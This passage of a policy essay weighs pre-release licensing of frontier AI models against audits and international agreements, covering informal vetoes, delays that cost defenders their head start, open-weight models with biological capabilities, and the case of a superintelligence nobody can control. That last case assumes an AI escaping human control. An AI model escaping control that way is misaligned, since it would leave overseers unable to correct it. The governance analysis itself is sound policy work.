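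Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they think the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. To guard against abuse of the ban, they propose shared international control, narrow powers and openness. This is a strong argument for controlling development, but a much weaker one for a licence that applies only at release. Such a licence can concentrate power even when it works as designed, because the company may keep using the refused model itself, and the government that refused it may be the only other organisation with access.

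Officials can also use a veto for purposes unrelated to safety. The Common Dreams article, which argues for a much stricter regime than the present one, warns that no administration should be able to use it to extract favours, such as unrestricted military access to AI models. In May 2026, after the White House had stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos, Zvi wrote that a formal and narrow power to block the largest models may already be necessary. But he expects informal vetoes to reward well-connected companies, and says they enable "massive corruption". An arbitrary veto might let the most dangerous model through because its developer has good connections.

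The loss of defensive uses is more immediate. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who fix them, but they need it before attackers get something similar. If an equivalent open-weight model follows about three months after a closed one, a 30-day delay that also applied to defenders would use up about a third of their head start. Zvi wondered whether the Mythos decision had this effect on European companies that wanted to secure their systems. An official who blocks such a model avoids blame for attacks made with it, and is unlikely to be blamed if a hospital can't find its own software flaws in time.

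Scher and colleagues reply that defence will not always be possible. Even if defenders could eventually secure all important software, attackers would probably have the advantage for a time, and some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be too hard to defend against. That seems right, so the answer depends on the danger. Giving defenders early access makes good sense for flaws they can repair in weeks, but there is much less to gain from widely releasing a model that can design a pathogen when the vaccine would take a year.

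### When the objection succeeds

The objection defeats the case for an imperfect regime if the stricter alternative meets three conditions. It must leave a lower chance of catastrophe, counting models from companies and countries it doesn't reach. It must do so early enough, since an agency that becomes effective in its seventh year can't stop a model released in its second. And the powers it creates must not add as much extreme risk as they remove.

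Models with published weights and dangerous biological abilities come closest to meeting these conditions. Nobody can recall them, so a regime that misses one can do almost nothing to correct the mistake later. Few developers can build the most capable ones, and refusing a release deprives defenders of relatively little. If the regulator also has enough examiners for this small group, or may hold a model back until it does, "one is too many" is close to the right policy. But foreign developers could eventually release similar models, so the objection supports national licensing only while the refused developer is well ahead of them. After that, it supports an agreement between governments.

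The objection would also succeed against any release of a superintelligence that nobody knew how to control, if the first premise is true of such a system. Licences and audits would then be inadequate, because no examiner could tell a safe model from an unsafe one. The objector should be asking for an enforced international ban and be ready to explain who will inspect the data centres.

The objection fails when licensing is strict only in law. If an understaffed licensing agency lets through a greater number of dangerous models than audits and supervision would, the severity of a catastrophe counts against licensing. The objection also fails for hosted models whose dangers a developer can correct quickly, at least while early access helps defenders more than attackers. And it can't justify a national licence by appealing to perfect safety, because a licence doesn't provide that and no record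 could show that it did.
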